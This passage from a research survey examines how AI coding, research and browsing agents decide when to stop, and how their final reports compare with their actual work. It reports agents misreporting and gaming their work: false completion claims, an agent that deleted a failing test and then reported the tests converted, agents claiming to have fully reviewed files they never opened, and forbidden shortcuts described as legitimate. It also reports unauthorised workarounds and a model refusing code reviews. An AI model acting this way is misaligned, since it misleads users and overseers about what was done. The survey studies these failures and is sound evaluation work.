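The researchers then repeated the runs with one more tool, which let agents escalate the problem to a person. Using it ended the run and filed a ticket that described the obstacle, the fixes tried and the help needed. The researchers told agents to use it for persistent problems they couldn't resolve themselves.

In pairs of runs where the agent gathered sufficient evidence both with and without the option, the option cut the share of runs that hit a limit from 34.0% to 6.7%. (The 34.0% differs from the 33.5% above because this comparison excludes all other pairs.) The average number of tool calls after the agent had sufficient evidence fell from 38.9 to 17.5. Agents reached that point at almost exactly the same step in both conditions, so the option changed what they did once they had the evidence. Some agents also attempted unauthorised workarounds,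 always after the evidence was sufficient, and the option cut the share of runs with such attempts from 3.89% to 0.68%.

The researchers always added the tool and its instructions together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the improvement. The original way to stop honestly was also awkward, because an agent had to call a tool named for completing the task to report that it hadn't completed it. An agent with a strict idea of completion might have avoided the tool for that reason.

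The option also led some agents to give up too soon. In ten runs, an agent handed the task back with no repair, although the environment would have recovered after two failed calls. Nine of these runs came from GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. The premature handoffs can't account for all of that drop, which amounts to about 13 repairs in 204 runs. Averaged over the eight models, success on temporary faults fell by less than one percentage point. For most users, having far fewer exhausted budgets would outweigh that loss, but Terra didn't gain this benefit because it had never exhausted its budget at a persistent barrier even without the option.

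Stopping in time is also of limited use if the next person can't continue the work. A model judged 3,149 tickets and rated 74.1% of them sufficient for someone to act on. The tickets nearly always named the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% didn't fully describe what the agent had already changed or tested.

Qwen3-Coder 30B submitted a ticket in only 19.7% of blocked runs. The researchers therefore added a monitor to its harness that responded to patterns of failed actions by inserting a partly completed ticket and a reminder to review what work was still possible. Unlike a completion gate, the monitor left the decision to the agent. On 102 new tasks, the share of blocked runs with an accepted escalation rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. In this test, an accepted escalation also cleared the obstacle so that the agent could continue, and the share of successful repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.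 Results on tasks without faults barely changed.

### Acting on the evidence

ImpasseBench shows that the evidence was in the agent's context, but not that the agent drew the right conclusion from it. Haiku may have read every error message and still believed that the next command would work. Zhang and colleagues tested that possibility in their experiments with failing search tools, in which agents recognised useless results and kept searching anyway. They asked three small models to estimate their chance of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Two of the models often acted against their own estimates. When its estimates favoured answering immediately, Llama-3.1-8B did so in about 5% of cases (32 of 595), and Qwen2.5-7B in about 11% (267 of 2,443).

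Even when the harness displayed a running count of useless results at every step, the three small models were no more likely to stop after a longer unbroken run of them, so losing count wasn't the problem either. Zhang and colleagues also offered a slower backup search tool that worked. Two Qwen3 models switched to it after the first useless result, but Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17% of questions by the fourth action. The models that didn't respond to the evidence were small, but the results suggest that an exit such as the escalation option helps only agents that are inclined to use it.

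An agent can therefore keep its goal and still fail to stop. For example, an agent that tries for the fortieth time to edit a read-only file is still trying to fix the bug it was assigned. A reviewer who asked only whether that action served the task, as in *3D GameDev Arena*, might well say yes. Holding firmly to the goal may even make the agent less likely to stop, because it treats each failure as a reason to try something else.

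That could happen without the agent's standard drifting. Kimi hit a limit in 1.0% of ordinary runs and 87.1% of runs with a persistent barrier, as one would expect if it followed a single rule throughout, such as "stop when the bug is fixed". Under that rule, an agent that can't fix the bug keeps working until it hits a limit. This would be criterion mismatch, and it would also explain why an extra tool and a few sentences of instruction, both present from the first step, made such a large difference.

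## Benchmarks that compare the agent's own check with an outside check

An agent that meets no obstacles can still stop too early, because its own tests pass on faulty or unfinished work. To measure how often this happens, researchers let the agent decide when to stop, then run a separate check that it never saw. If that check fails, they review the run to find out what the agent had tested.

### What agents test before they stop

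*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 51 tasks. In each, the agent had to get the code from a published research project running on a fresh cloud machine, then write a short file reporting the setup's status as success, partial or failed. A hidden verifier then ran a small version of one of the project's experiments and inspected the output. The DeployBench researchers' own setup passed on all 51 tasks, so every task was possible.

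The models passed between 7.8% and 51.0% of the tasks, and 181 of the 255 runs failed. The agent ended 102 of these itself, 52 ran out of time, and 27 ran out of steps. The agent reported success in 60 of the 102 failed runs it ended, making them false completions.

The table covers every run that the agent ended itself, including those that passed.

| Model | Runs the agent ended | Passed | Failed, reported success | Failed, other report |
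|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 31 | 19 | 12 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 28 | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Grok-4.20 | 32 | 4 | 11 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 45 | 3 | 17 | 25 |

Agents reported success in 60 failing runs and in at most 58 of the 59 passing runs, since one passing run ended with a report of only partial success. A report of success was therefore right at most about half the time, although DeepSeek's reports were right much more often. The three strongest models never reported an incomplete setup in the failed runs they ended.

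Wang and colleagues also count 32 failed runs with a "partial" status as disagreements between the report and the verifier. That seems harsh, since "partial" fairly describes a setup that doesn't fully work. On one task, GPT-5.4-Mini had to build an old storage system whose code no longer compiles with modern libraries. It patched the easy parts, stopped and reported partial success. GPT-5.3-Codex got the same system working by writing the missing compatibility code, so GPT-5.4-Mini had stopped too early, but it reported its result honestly.

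In 86 of the 102 failed runs that the agent ended, it had done some real testing by running a script, program or model from the project. In the other 16, it had only done something superficial, such as importing a library or displaying a help message. The paper calls meaningful checks "self-validation drift" when they still fall short because the agent tests the wrong thing, tests it too weakly or overlooks a requirement.

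When GPT-5.3-Codex set up AdaLoRA, a method for fine-tuning language models efficiently, it built a toy model with the project's library, confirmed that the model ran, and reported success. The verifier ran the project's own script for fine-tuning a real language model, and the script crashed because the agent had not installed a required package.

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) gives examples of the other errors, from a task where agents had to rebuild existing programs from scratch. One agent rebuilt a database tool and tested it without connecting to a database, which is too weak a check. Another rebuilt a typing-practice program and compared its output with the original's, but first merged the normal output with the error messages, so it could not have noticed if text meant for one went to the other. In both cases the agent's tests passed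 while many hidden tests failed.

Despite its name, self-validation drift is a mismatch between the agent's last check and the verifier at the end of a run. Wang and colleagues did not compare that last check with what the agent had intended to check at the start. The standard may well have been weak from the first step, because the instructions asked only for a "simple smoke test" (a quick check that the software runs at all), such as a small demo, and told the agent not to run the full experiments. An agent that tested a toy model was roughly following those instructions. But they also told the agent to install all the dependencies and warned that the user would run experiments on the machine later, so a careful agent had reason to test more.

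### How far to trust a passing self-test

A good self-test must accept correct work as well as expose errors, so failed runs alone aren't enough to judge how informative it is. Luo and colleagues measured both abilities in ten agents on TerminalBench 2.1. For each run, they recorded whether the agent's first complete solution was right, whether its first round of checks exposed an error, and whether its final solution was right.

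The table applies their average rates to 100 first solutions. It leaves out the checks that gave no usable result, which were fewer than 1%.

| | Checks exposed an error | Checks exposed no error |
|---|---|---|
| Solution right (32) | 3 false alarms | 29 correct passes |
| Solution wrong (68) | 42 detected errors | 26 missed errors |

The self-tests wrongly failed about 10% of correct solutions and wrongly passed about 39% of incorrect ones. Solutions that failed were in fact incorrect about 93% of the time, but those that passed were correct only about 52% of the time. J, the measure of verifier quality from stopping theory, would be about 0.52, close to the 0.55 for the invented self-test in the 100-patch example.

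When GPT-5.5's own tests passed a solution, it was right 64% of the time, compared with 30% for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The gap arose because GPT-5.5 was right the first time in 49% of cases and Qwen in only 12%. GPT-5.5 caught a smaller share of its wrong first solutions, 50% compared with Qwen's 70%, presumably because it made fewer obvious mistakes and its remaining errors were harder to catch.

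These rates depend on how language models labelled the checks. The models were instructed to count a narrow check, such as confirming that a file exists, as a pass if it succeeded. They were also instructed to count an error as exposed if it was visible in the output, even if the agent didn't notice it. The 61% detection rate may therefore be too high, and agents may never have noticed some of the "detected" errors that they failed to repair.

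The labels also cover only the first round of checks, up to the first repair. Repairs of errors exposed in that round account for roughly three quarters of the 25-point gain in accuracy that followed the first complete solution. Later checks probably caught some of the other errors, but those checks aren't labeled, so the study can't show whether agents became more or less demanding as they worked.

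As a remedy, Luo and colleagues in the same study trained smaller models on demonstrations in which the smaller model produced a complete solution and a stronger model then took over to check and repair it. Models trained this way scored 4.5 to 8.6 points higher on TerminalBench than models trained by the usual method, in which the stronger model demonstrates the whole task. On SWE-bench Verified, which was not part of the training, whole-task demonstrations lowered scores by 6.4 to 25.9 points, while the takeover method changed them by between −2.2 and +4.3 points.

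A plausible explanation is that a model learns more from seeing its own kinds of mistakes caught than from watching a stronger model check better work. But better checking was only part of the improvement. The trained agents gained an average of 12.7 points over the untrained models, about 7.2 from work after the first complete solution and 5.5 from better first solutions. They also took 12% to 36% fewer turns than the untrained models on tasks that all versions could solve, so they hadn't simply learned to check for longer.

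### Running out of time and stopping early

The share of failures caused by bad stopping decisions depends heavily on how much time the agent has. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models 90 minutes for each of 46 tasks, half the time that *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* allowed. It scored each task from 0 to 1, with partial credit for subtasks, and counted a task as solved at 0.95.

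Of 660 unsolved runs, 518 (about 79%) ran out of time and 124 (19%) ended because the agent stopped early. Most of the rest were technical failures. These shares are approximate because the paper's totals for runs and passes imply 732 unsolved runs. In *DeployBench*, agents ended 56% of the failed runs themselves.

Timed-out runs had low average scores, from 0.10 to 0.35 depending on the model, so the agents that ran out of time were not mostly polishing finished work.

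When agents stopped early, how much work they had completed varied widely. Kimi K2.6 averaged a score of 0.11 in these runs, and Kimi K2.7 Code averaged 0.51. Li and colleagues call an early exit with a score of at least 0.75 a "false finish" and found 14 of them. They interpret these as cases where the agent overestimated how complete its work was.

That may be right, but half of the 14 came from a single task, in which the agent acts as a lawyer and answers questions about some 600 documents. Seven models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. They may have answered every question and got some wrong, rather than knowingly left work unfinished. The score also doesn't show whether an agent believed it had finished or gave up and said so.

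An agent whose standard was weak from the beginning would also do poorly on many of the tasks. The tests the agent can see cover file formats and a few simple examples, while most of the credit depends on harder hidden cases. An agent that had always planned to stop once the visible tests passed would stop too early, even though its standard had not drifted.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more extreme case of stopping early. Agents in the study had to carry out research projects alone in six stages, from forming a hypothesis to reviewing the final report. In one run, Qwen3.7-Max wrote a hypothesis, reported that it had completed the ideation stage and was ready for its next instruction, and stopped. The run lasted about 65 seconds and produced no experiment or report.

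The agent had completed the ideation stage, so this was not a false completion. Its mistake was to hand control back to a user at the end of that stage, when no user was there to reply. In another run, the same model started a forecasting job in the background and asked what it should focus on next. The harness ended the run and killed the job.

Fei and colleagues couldn't rule out that limited time and token budgets contribute to early stops in general, but an agent that stops after 65 seconds still has plenty of time. Early stops were also uncommon. Stopping early, over-tuning minor settings and persisting with a failed approach together made up about 3% of the failures an AI reviewer identified in 800 runs.

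Far more often, in 82.5% of runs, the reviewer reported that the agent had found a serious flaw in its own work and submitted the work anyway. In one run, the agent compared a simple model for forecasting a building's energy use with a neural network that had barely learned anything. In its own review, the agent called the headline result "uninterpretable", yet it still opened the abstract with the simple model's 22.4% advantage. A better check wouldn't have helped, because the existing one had already found the problem. The 82.5% figure is uncertain, though, because the researchers consider the reviewer's labels for this group of failures less reliable than the others.

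### Runs that agents can end and runs that must continue

If agents stop too early, making them continue should improve their work. Lyu and colleagues tried this while studying whether coding agents do better with subagents, which are helper agents that work in parallel. In most of their tasks, the agent gets a program's documentation and a copy it can run, and has to write new source code for the program. It can test its version by giving both programs the same input and comparing the results.

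In ordinary runs, the agent worked until it declared the task complete. In extended runs, each time the agent declared the task complete, the harness sent it the remaining time and an instruction to keep comparing the two programs on new inputs.

The most direct comparison is a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 worked alone on a program for managing database structures. It stopped after an hour, with 81.7% of the hidden tests passing. When the run was extended to four hours, it reached 91.1%, so it had stopped while it could still do useful work. It reached 91.5% without an extension when given a one-sentence instruction at the start to explore the original program thoroughly first. Each figure comes from one run, and repeated runs of another model differed by about seven points on average, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

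GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to gain more from extra time on three hard tasks. Ordinary runs on these tasks had passed only about half of the hidden tests, while the extended runs reached a median of about 75%. The extended runs lasted 8 to 20 hours and cost $128 to $435 each, compared with about $6 for an average ordinary run. This is only a rough comparison, because the researchers chose the tasks based on the ordinary runs' poor results and used a newer version of the harness and a lower reasoning setting for the extended runs.

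The message also told the agent how to test its work, so extra time isn't the only possible cause of the gains. Lyu and colleagues tested a similar instruction, the sentence about exploring the original program, on 16 hard tasks without extending the runs. The table shows the results for agents working alone.

| Model | Ordinary run | Average change with the sentence | Median change | Length of ordinary run |
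|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | +6.7 points | +1.3 points | 32 minutes |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | +0.8 points | +2.5 points | 19 minutes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | −1.5 points | −0.8 points | 67 minutes |

A few tasks with large gains account for most of GPT-5.6 Sol's average gain. The researchers read 17 of its ordinary runs, and in every one the agent stopped right after a check passed. GPT-6.1 Sol worked for twice as long without being told to and scored much higher, which suggests early stopping is becoming less of a problem on these tasks. The sentence may also have done nothing for GPT-6.1 Sol because it was already testing about as much as was useful.

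For more checking to help, an agent also needs something reliable to check against. On four tasks with a written specification but no working program, the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol to check every example in the specification, and its score fell on all four.

Continuing can also break work that was already correct. In one extended run with subagents, the main agent was rebuilding a compiler and added a rule that rejected any text string followed by a line break. Every import line in the language contains such a string, so programs with imports stopped working. The agent then ran 27 checks, but all used one-line programs and none exposed the fault.

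### Weak from the start, or weaker over time?

The benchmark result doesn't show whether the agent planned the toy-model test in the AdaLoRA case from the start or settled for it after giving up on the real experiment. The 65-second research run is easier to interpret because it left almost no time for the agent's standard to drift.

The *DeployBench* recordings may contain some of the missing evidence. *DeployBench* instructed agents to work out a minimal test while reading the paper, before installing anything. GPT-5.3-Codex also used a to-do list tool in 50 of its 51 runs. If an early list included the project's training script and the agent's last check used a toy model, the agent's standard had probably dropped, unless it learned something in between that justified the easier test.

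Another experiment by Lyu and colleagues comes closer to separating the two explanations. After a single agent had worked on a program for 8 to 12 hours, they continued from its code in two ways. In one, the agent kept its conversation, with automatic compaction. In the other, the same model started with an empty conversation, which the researchers cleared again every three hours. The fresh sessions made faster progress in the first hour in all six comparisons, which covered three programs and two models.

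The difference was largest when GPT-6.1 Sol rebuilt a tool for displaying changes between files. For the first hour, the old session tested only syntax highlighting, which its notes listed as the only unfinished item. Six hours after that, it still hadn't got any more tests to pass. The fresh sessions read the notes and the manual, tried a range of options and got 10 to 20 more tests passing within half an hour.

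The same model checked the same code more widely when it had no history, so the long conversation had apparently narrowed what the agent treated as worth checking. A standard that was weak from the start can't easily explain this difference. The narrowing could lead to criterion drift but doesn't demonstrate it. The harness allowed neither session to stop, so nobody knows whether the old session would have accepted a program that the fresh one would have rejected. The two sessions also ended with similar scores in the other five comparisons.

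The experiment would need only a small addition to test for drift. Before work resumed, the researchers could ask both sessions whether the program was finished. They would have to give the fresh session the results of all earlier checks, because an agent that hasn't seen any test results has good reason to be more doubtful.

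## Final reports compared with the record of what was done

An agent's report that its work is finished is only evidence about its stopping criterion. Suppose the migration agent stops after 31 endpoints and reports that it has migrated all 40. Two different failures could produce this report, word for word. The agent may have lost count and so misapplied the right criterion, or it may have known that nine endpoints were missing and stopped on a lower standard than the one it described.

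*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a real session that looks like the second case. An agent had to update a project's integration tests, which check that the parts of a program work together. It failed to convert one test and deleted it. In its reasoning just before the final report, it noted that it had removed the test and that "most of the core functionality remains intact". It then reported that it had converted the integration tests. The agent apparently stopped because the code compiled and most of it still worked, but a user who read only the report would have assumed it had met a stricter standard.

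A report can at least be checked, because the agent run contains every tool call.

### Reviews of files that agents never opened

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) built OverclaimBench, a benchmark that compares agents' final reports with the record of what they did. They asked 12 models to review five collections of files: the code of a billing service, a cloud infrastructure configuration, a payments service awaiting release, 240 files of mathematical proofs, and a software team's backlog. For each collection, the agents had to write a one-page brief and explain how they had scoped the review. Every collection fitted within the context of all eight proprietary models, so those models had room to read everything. The smallest collection was only about 17,000 tokens.

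A file counted as opened if a tool result showed the agent at least one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. For each of these incomplete reviews, a judging model compared the agent's final report with the list of files it had opened. The agent disclosed the gap in 19.6% of these runs, did not mention it in 27.5%, and falsely claimed a full review in 52.8%. Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups, 80.4% of the incomplete runs, misleading.

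| Model | Opened every file | Disclosed the gap | Left it unmentioned | Claimed a full review | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 13% | 14% | 48% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 8% | 46% | 28% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% | 95% |
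| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 20% | 5% | 35% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 10% | 15% | 42% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% | 82% |

Most models had 100 runs. Gemini had 40, because it refused the three reviews of code.

An agent that leaves files unopened hasn't necessarily stopped too early. It can write a good security brief from targeted searches, and there is nothing wrong with that if it explains its method. Falsely claiming a full review is misleading even if the brief is good. Saying nothing about how much was reviewed is more debatable, but the agents had been asked to explain their scope, so those that didn't left part of the request unanswered.

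Agents claimed a full review about as often in runs where they had read less than a tenth of the text as in runs where they had read nearly all of it. Losing track of a few files therefore can't account for all of the false claims.

Each collection also contained between one and four planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that had opened every file. This ratio is approximate because the comparison pools collections of different difficulty. The misses were linked to unread lines and not caused by the false claim itself. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. Agents that disclosed a gap in their review missed the most, 76.8%, but the disclosure warned their users.

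These rates would probably be lower on ordinary tasks. The researchers made the collections large and spread the evidence across many files, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

### Delegated reading

Smyth and colleagues also ran six of the models another 1,200 times. They told the models to delegate substantial parts of the review to subagents in half of these runs, and not to in the other half. They counted a file as opened if the main agent or a subagent had read from it.

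| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete runs | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading share of incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Delegation produced better reviews and fewer misleading reports overall, but when a gap remained, the agent was less likely to disclose it, possibly because the main agent had no information about the gap. The main agent receives its subagents' reports, which may not list the files they skipped. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A main agent that does this could have the right criterion for finishing and still make a false report.

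### Whether the agents know

OverclaimBench classifies a report by comparing it with the agent's tool calls, without judging intent, so its rate of misleading reports does not measure how often agents lie.

Some of the false reports look sincere. In a follow-up to the proof review, the researchers gave a model a single file with a defective step and asked for the usual sign-off. When the model approved the proof, it restated the step in its correct form, as though the file had contained that version. It also claimed to have checked the argument line by line and found every step justified, although the defective step was the only one with no justification. Smyth and colleagues suggest, without claiming to have established it, that the model recognised a familiar proof and mistook recognition for checking.

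Claiming to have read unopened files is harder to excuse, because the agent's own history shows which files it opened. But an agent that never looks back over its tool calls could believe it had read everything. The deleted test is better evidence that the agent knew its report was inaccurate, since it mentioned the deletion immediately before the report. That example shows that an agent can claim more than it has just acknowledged to be true, but not how often this happens.

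Smyth and colleagues propose two ways training could produce either kind of false report, but they tested neither. Graders who see only a convincing summary may reward an agent that claims completion and mark down one that discloses a gap. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported, so training never distinguished finishing the work from reporting it finished.

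Developers track the problem in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and safety tests. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its cards for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5, and that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its card for GPT-5.6. In an earlier card, OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. To fix this, it trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure.

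The three GPT-5.6 models came after that remedy, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. This doesn't prove that the remedy failed. Every OverclaimBench review could be completed, and training a model to admit that it can't do an impossible task may not teach it to disclose that it skipped part of a tedious one. There is also no comparison with the same models before the training.

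Newer models may cheat less but report their work no more accurately. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes tests in which Claude Fable 5.2 took forbidden shortcuts in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. At first, peralice suspected that the 10% were grading errors, because the model's account of its solutions sounded legitimate, but the numbers in the code differed from the ones the model had described. This evidence, which peralice calls very tentative, suggests that the two models overclaim about equally.

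### Reports to real developers

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues studied false or unsupported claims that agents made about their own work. They used *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of coding-agent sessions that developers recorded in their own repositories. They started with cases in which an agent admitted a problem after a user challenged its claim, and sorted 339 such claims into four categories.

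| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent updated one form and reported all changes in place, but other controls on the page still worked the old way |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent added four to-do files to an existing six and reported 14 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed silent audio on one component without isolating it |
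| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a fix "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for an older version |

A few claims belong to more than one category.

Agents that overstated their success had usually done real work. In one session, the agent merged the requested changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository. In another, the agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, which took 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt. These cases look more like weak self-testing, which benchmarks have also revealed, than concealment.

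To estimate how common such claims are, the researchers took a separate random sample of 435 reports and compared each with the preceding record. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.24%), and three or more in 57. This rate includes errors other than false completion, such as wrong counts and unsupported diagnoses. It could also understate unfaithful reporting, because the researchers didn't count a claim as unfaithful if the record couldn't settle it.

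Zhang's figure from the same collection, SWE-chat, is far lower. A judging model found severe overselling, defined as flagrant or having serious consequences, in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions. The two results are compatible, because most unfaithful claims are probably minor, like the miscounted to-do files. In sessions from Zhang's organisation, the research group Transluce, the severe rate was 0.1%. The tasks, users and mix of models differed, so the cause of the lower rate is unknown.

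When a user did challenge a claim, sorting it out took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (medians of three messages and 5.6 minutes). These figures leave out the time users spent reading and thinking, but include work that was necessary anyway, such as pushing the changes to the right repository. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 17.9% of messages from other sessions, though some of that was surely annoyance at software that still didn't work.

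The record often contains enough information to catch the error. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report with the history before it and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It flagged 59.7% of those the researchers had marked. A version that used their categories to check each claim against the record flagged 87.0%, and about 91% of its flags were right. These scores depend on the researchers' own labels, which may be wrong in the same places as the detector.

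### Short reports and abandoned plans

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the agent's stated plan, tool calls, and final report across the 5,851 sessions of SWE-chat. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions.

That figure mostly reflects how short reports are. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report had four claims. The method matched each claim to at most one action, so a four-claim report could cover no more than 7% of a 59-action log. Even "I migrated 31 endpoints" would count as a mention of one action. Reports were also almost equally sparse whether or not the developer later changed the agent's code, differing by only 1.6 percentage points.

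The more interesting result is that reports leaned back towards the original plan when the agent had departed from it. The researchers reduced each record to a sequence of six action types, such as reading, writing and executing, and calculated

repair = LCS(R, P)/|R| − LCS(R, L)/|R|

R is the report, P the plan and L the log of actions. LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both sequences in the same order, and |R| is the number of steps in the report. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file and edits it twice, then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both reported steps are in the plan but only one is in the log, so repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

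Repair was positive in only 38.7% of the 2,327 sessions that had all three records, and its median was zero. It tended to be higher in sessions with more divergence, which is the share of the plan that the log did not match in order (rank correlation 0.55).

Part of that correlation follows from the definitions. Repair can be positive only when the agent departed from the plan, because if it carried out the whole plan in order, every step that the report shares with the plan is also in the log. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the three sequences, but that doesn't remove this constraint. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence that agents write their reports from their plans than it first appears.

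One of the study's two validation checks also failed. A language model had decided whether the log supported many of the claims, and the researchers judged 99 of those claims by hand. The model found 67% of them supported, while the researchers found 36% supported. Agreement between the model and the researchers, corrected for chance, was only 0.185. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from their estimate that 35.3% of all claims were unsupported. The other check, on how well a model extracted plans from the agents' messages, passed.

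The claims the researchers read themselves are easier to interpret. One agent searched the test files without running any tests, then reported that all tests passed. Another reported pushing its changes, but the log contained no push. If agents tend to describe the plan they abandoned, their reports would hide criterion drift. For example, a migration agent that dropped its end-to-end checks partway through might still report having run them on every endpoint.

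### Which sessions reach the logs

All three studies of real use draw on SWE-chat, so they don't confirm each other independently. The developers in the dataset chose to record and publish their sessions, so it favours early adopters and excludes companies' private code. Claude Code accounts for 82.9% of the sessions. Logs enter the dataset when a developer pushes them to a public repository, so sessions that went badly and were abandoned may be missing, which would make agents look more reliable than they are.

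The four categories also include only claims where the user noticed the problem and the agent admitted it. Users can easily notice a feature that fails on the next click, but a skipped file in a security review may go unnoticed for months. The 339 claims therefore exclude any premature stop that nobody noticed. The random sample of 435 reports doesn't depend on user complaints, but it can show that a report is wrong only if the record is detailed enough to contradict the agent.

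Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could measure divergence only in the 2,646 sessions where the agent had stated a plan. Agents may be more likely to state a plan when the task is long, so the result may not hold for short requests.

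## Studies of browsing and search agents

Unlike a coding agent, which can run tests before it stops, a browsing agent usually has no test suite and must judge from the pages it has seen whether it booked the right room or found the right answer. The decisive evidence may be a confirmation message that appears once and disappears at the next click. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an operation can also fail without a visible warning, and that a screen can show an edit the agent never saved.

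A search has no natural end either. If a user asks for every company that meets certain conditions, an agent that has found 20 cannot tell from its list whether a 21st exists. *DeepSearchQA* (2026), a benchmark of exhaustive searches, describes judging when a list is complete as perhaps the most critical ability such agents need.

### A habit learned in training

Training can teach a browsing agent to stop at the wrong time. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on about 3,100 recorded examples of single interactions with a website, such as setting a filter or uploading a file. They added some examples that chained two interactions or corrected a mistake. The examples ended with the agent declaring itself done.

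On unfamiliar websites, the trained agent's success rate on single interactions rose from 55.3% to 80.3%. It did much worse on whole tasks, which require several interactions in a row.

| Benchmark | Median steps, untrained | Median steps, trained | Success, untrained | Success, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own test sites | 18 | 9 | 38.7% | 39.2% |
| WebArena-Lite | 40 | 8 | 27.1% | 20.3% |
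| WebVoyager | 80 | 9 | 45.5% | 32.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 100 | 14 | 17.9% | 8.6% |

The drops from 40 and from 100 need careful interpretation because those numbers were also the step limits. The untrained agent hit the limit in 56% of its WebArena-Lite runs, so most of its runs there ended without the agent deciding to stop. Training made the agent stop too soon instead.

To find out whether early stopping caused the low scores, the researchers retrained the model on the same steps without the final "done" steps. They tested it only on WebArena-Lite and their own test sites, where the early exits disappeared and 96% of runs used all 40 steps. The success rate did not change by more than the margin of error. It was 22.5% on WebArena-Lite, compared with 20.3% for the agent that stopped early, and 34.4% on the test sites, compared with 39.2%. The extra steps apparently didn't help because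 the agent couldn't combine the interactions it had learned. Doubling the step limit also didn't help small search agents with a broken search tool.

Adding a planner raised success to 36.4% on WebArena-Lite and 58.1% on the test sites. The planner, an untrained copy of the same model, split each task into single interactions, gave them to the trained model one at a time, and decided when the whole task was finished. The trained model's tendency to stop after one interaction did no harm, because each instruction asked for only one.

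The trained agent had this habit from the start of every run, so its early exits are a case of criterion mismatch. Pham-Dinh and colleagues didn't measure whether the agent also became more or less ready to stop during a run.

Training can also instill the opposite habit. *SAAS* (2026) followed search agents through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The reward depended on the final answer, not on whether each search was necessary. Redundant searching rose throughout training, approaching 50% on the paper's measure.

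Yet *DoGBench* (2026) cites SeekBench, a benchmark in which search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. Both results could hold for the same agent if its stopping depended on something other than the evidence. For example, an agent that always stopped after about ten searches would stop too late on easy questions and too early on hard ones. *DoGBench* also cites a study, CaRT, which found that models may rely on cues such as the number of turns.

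### The dress with the unchecked warranty

For *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) built ten imitation websites that record which page an agent is on and which details it has uncovered. Many of their 1,800 tasks include decoys, items that look right in the search results but differ from the target in a detail shown on their own pages.

In one task, an agent had to find the women's dress with a two-year warranty and add it to the cart. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open agent, opened the first plausible dress, which was a decoy, and added it to the cart without scrolling down to the warranty. In its reasoning, it asserted that the dress came with a two-year warranty, and it declared the task done.

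The agent could state the requirement correctly but accepted it as met without evidence. Criterion drift can look like this, but the run lasted only three steps, and nothing suggests that the agent demanded more evidence at the first step than at the last.

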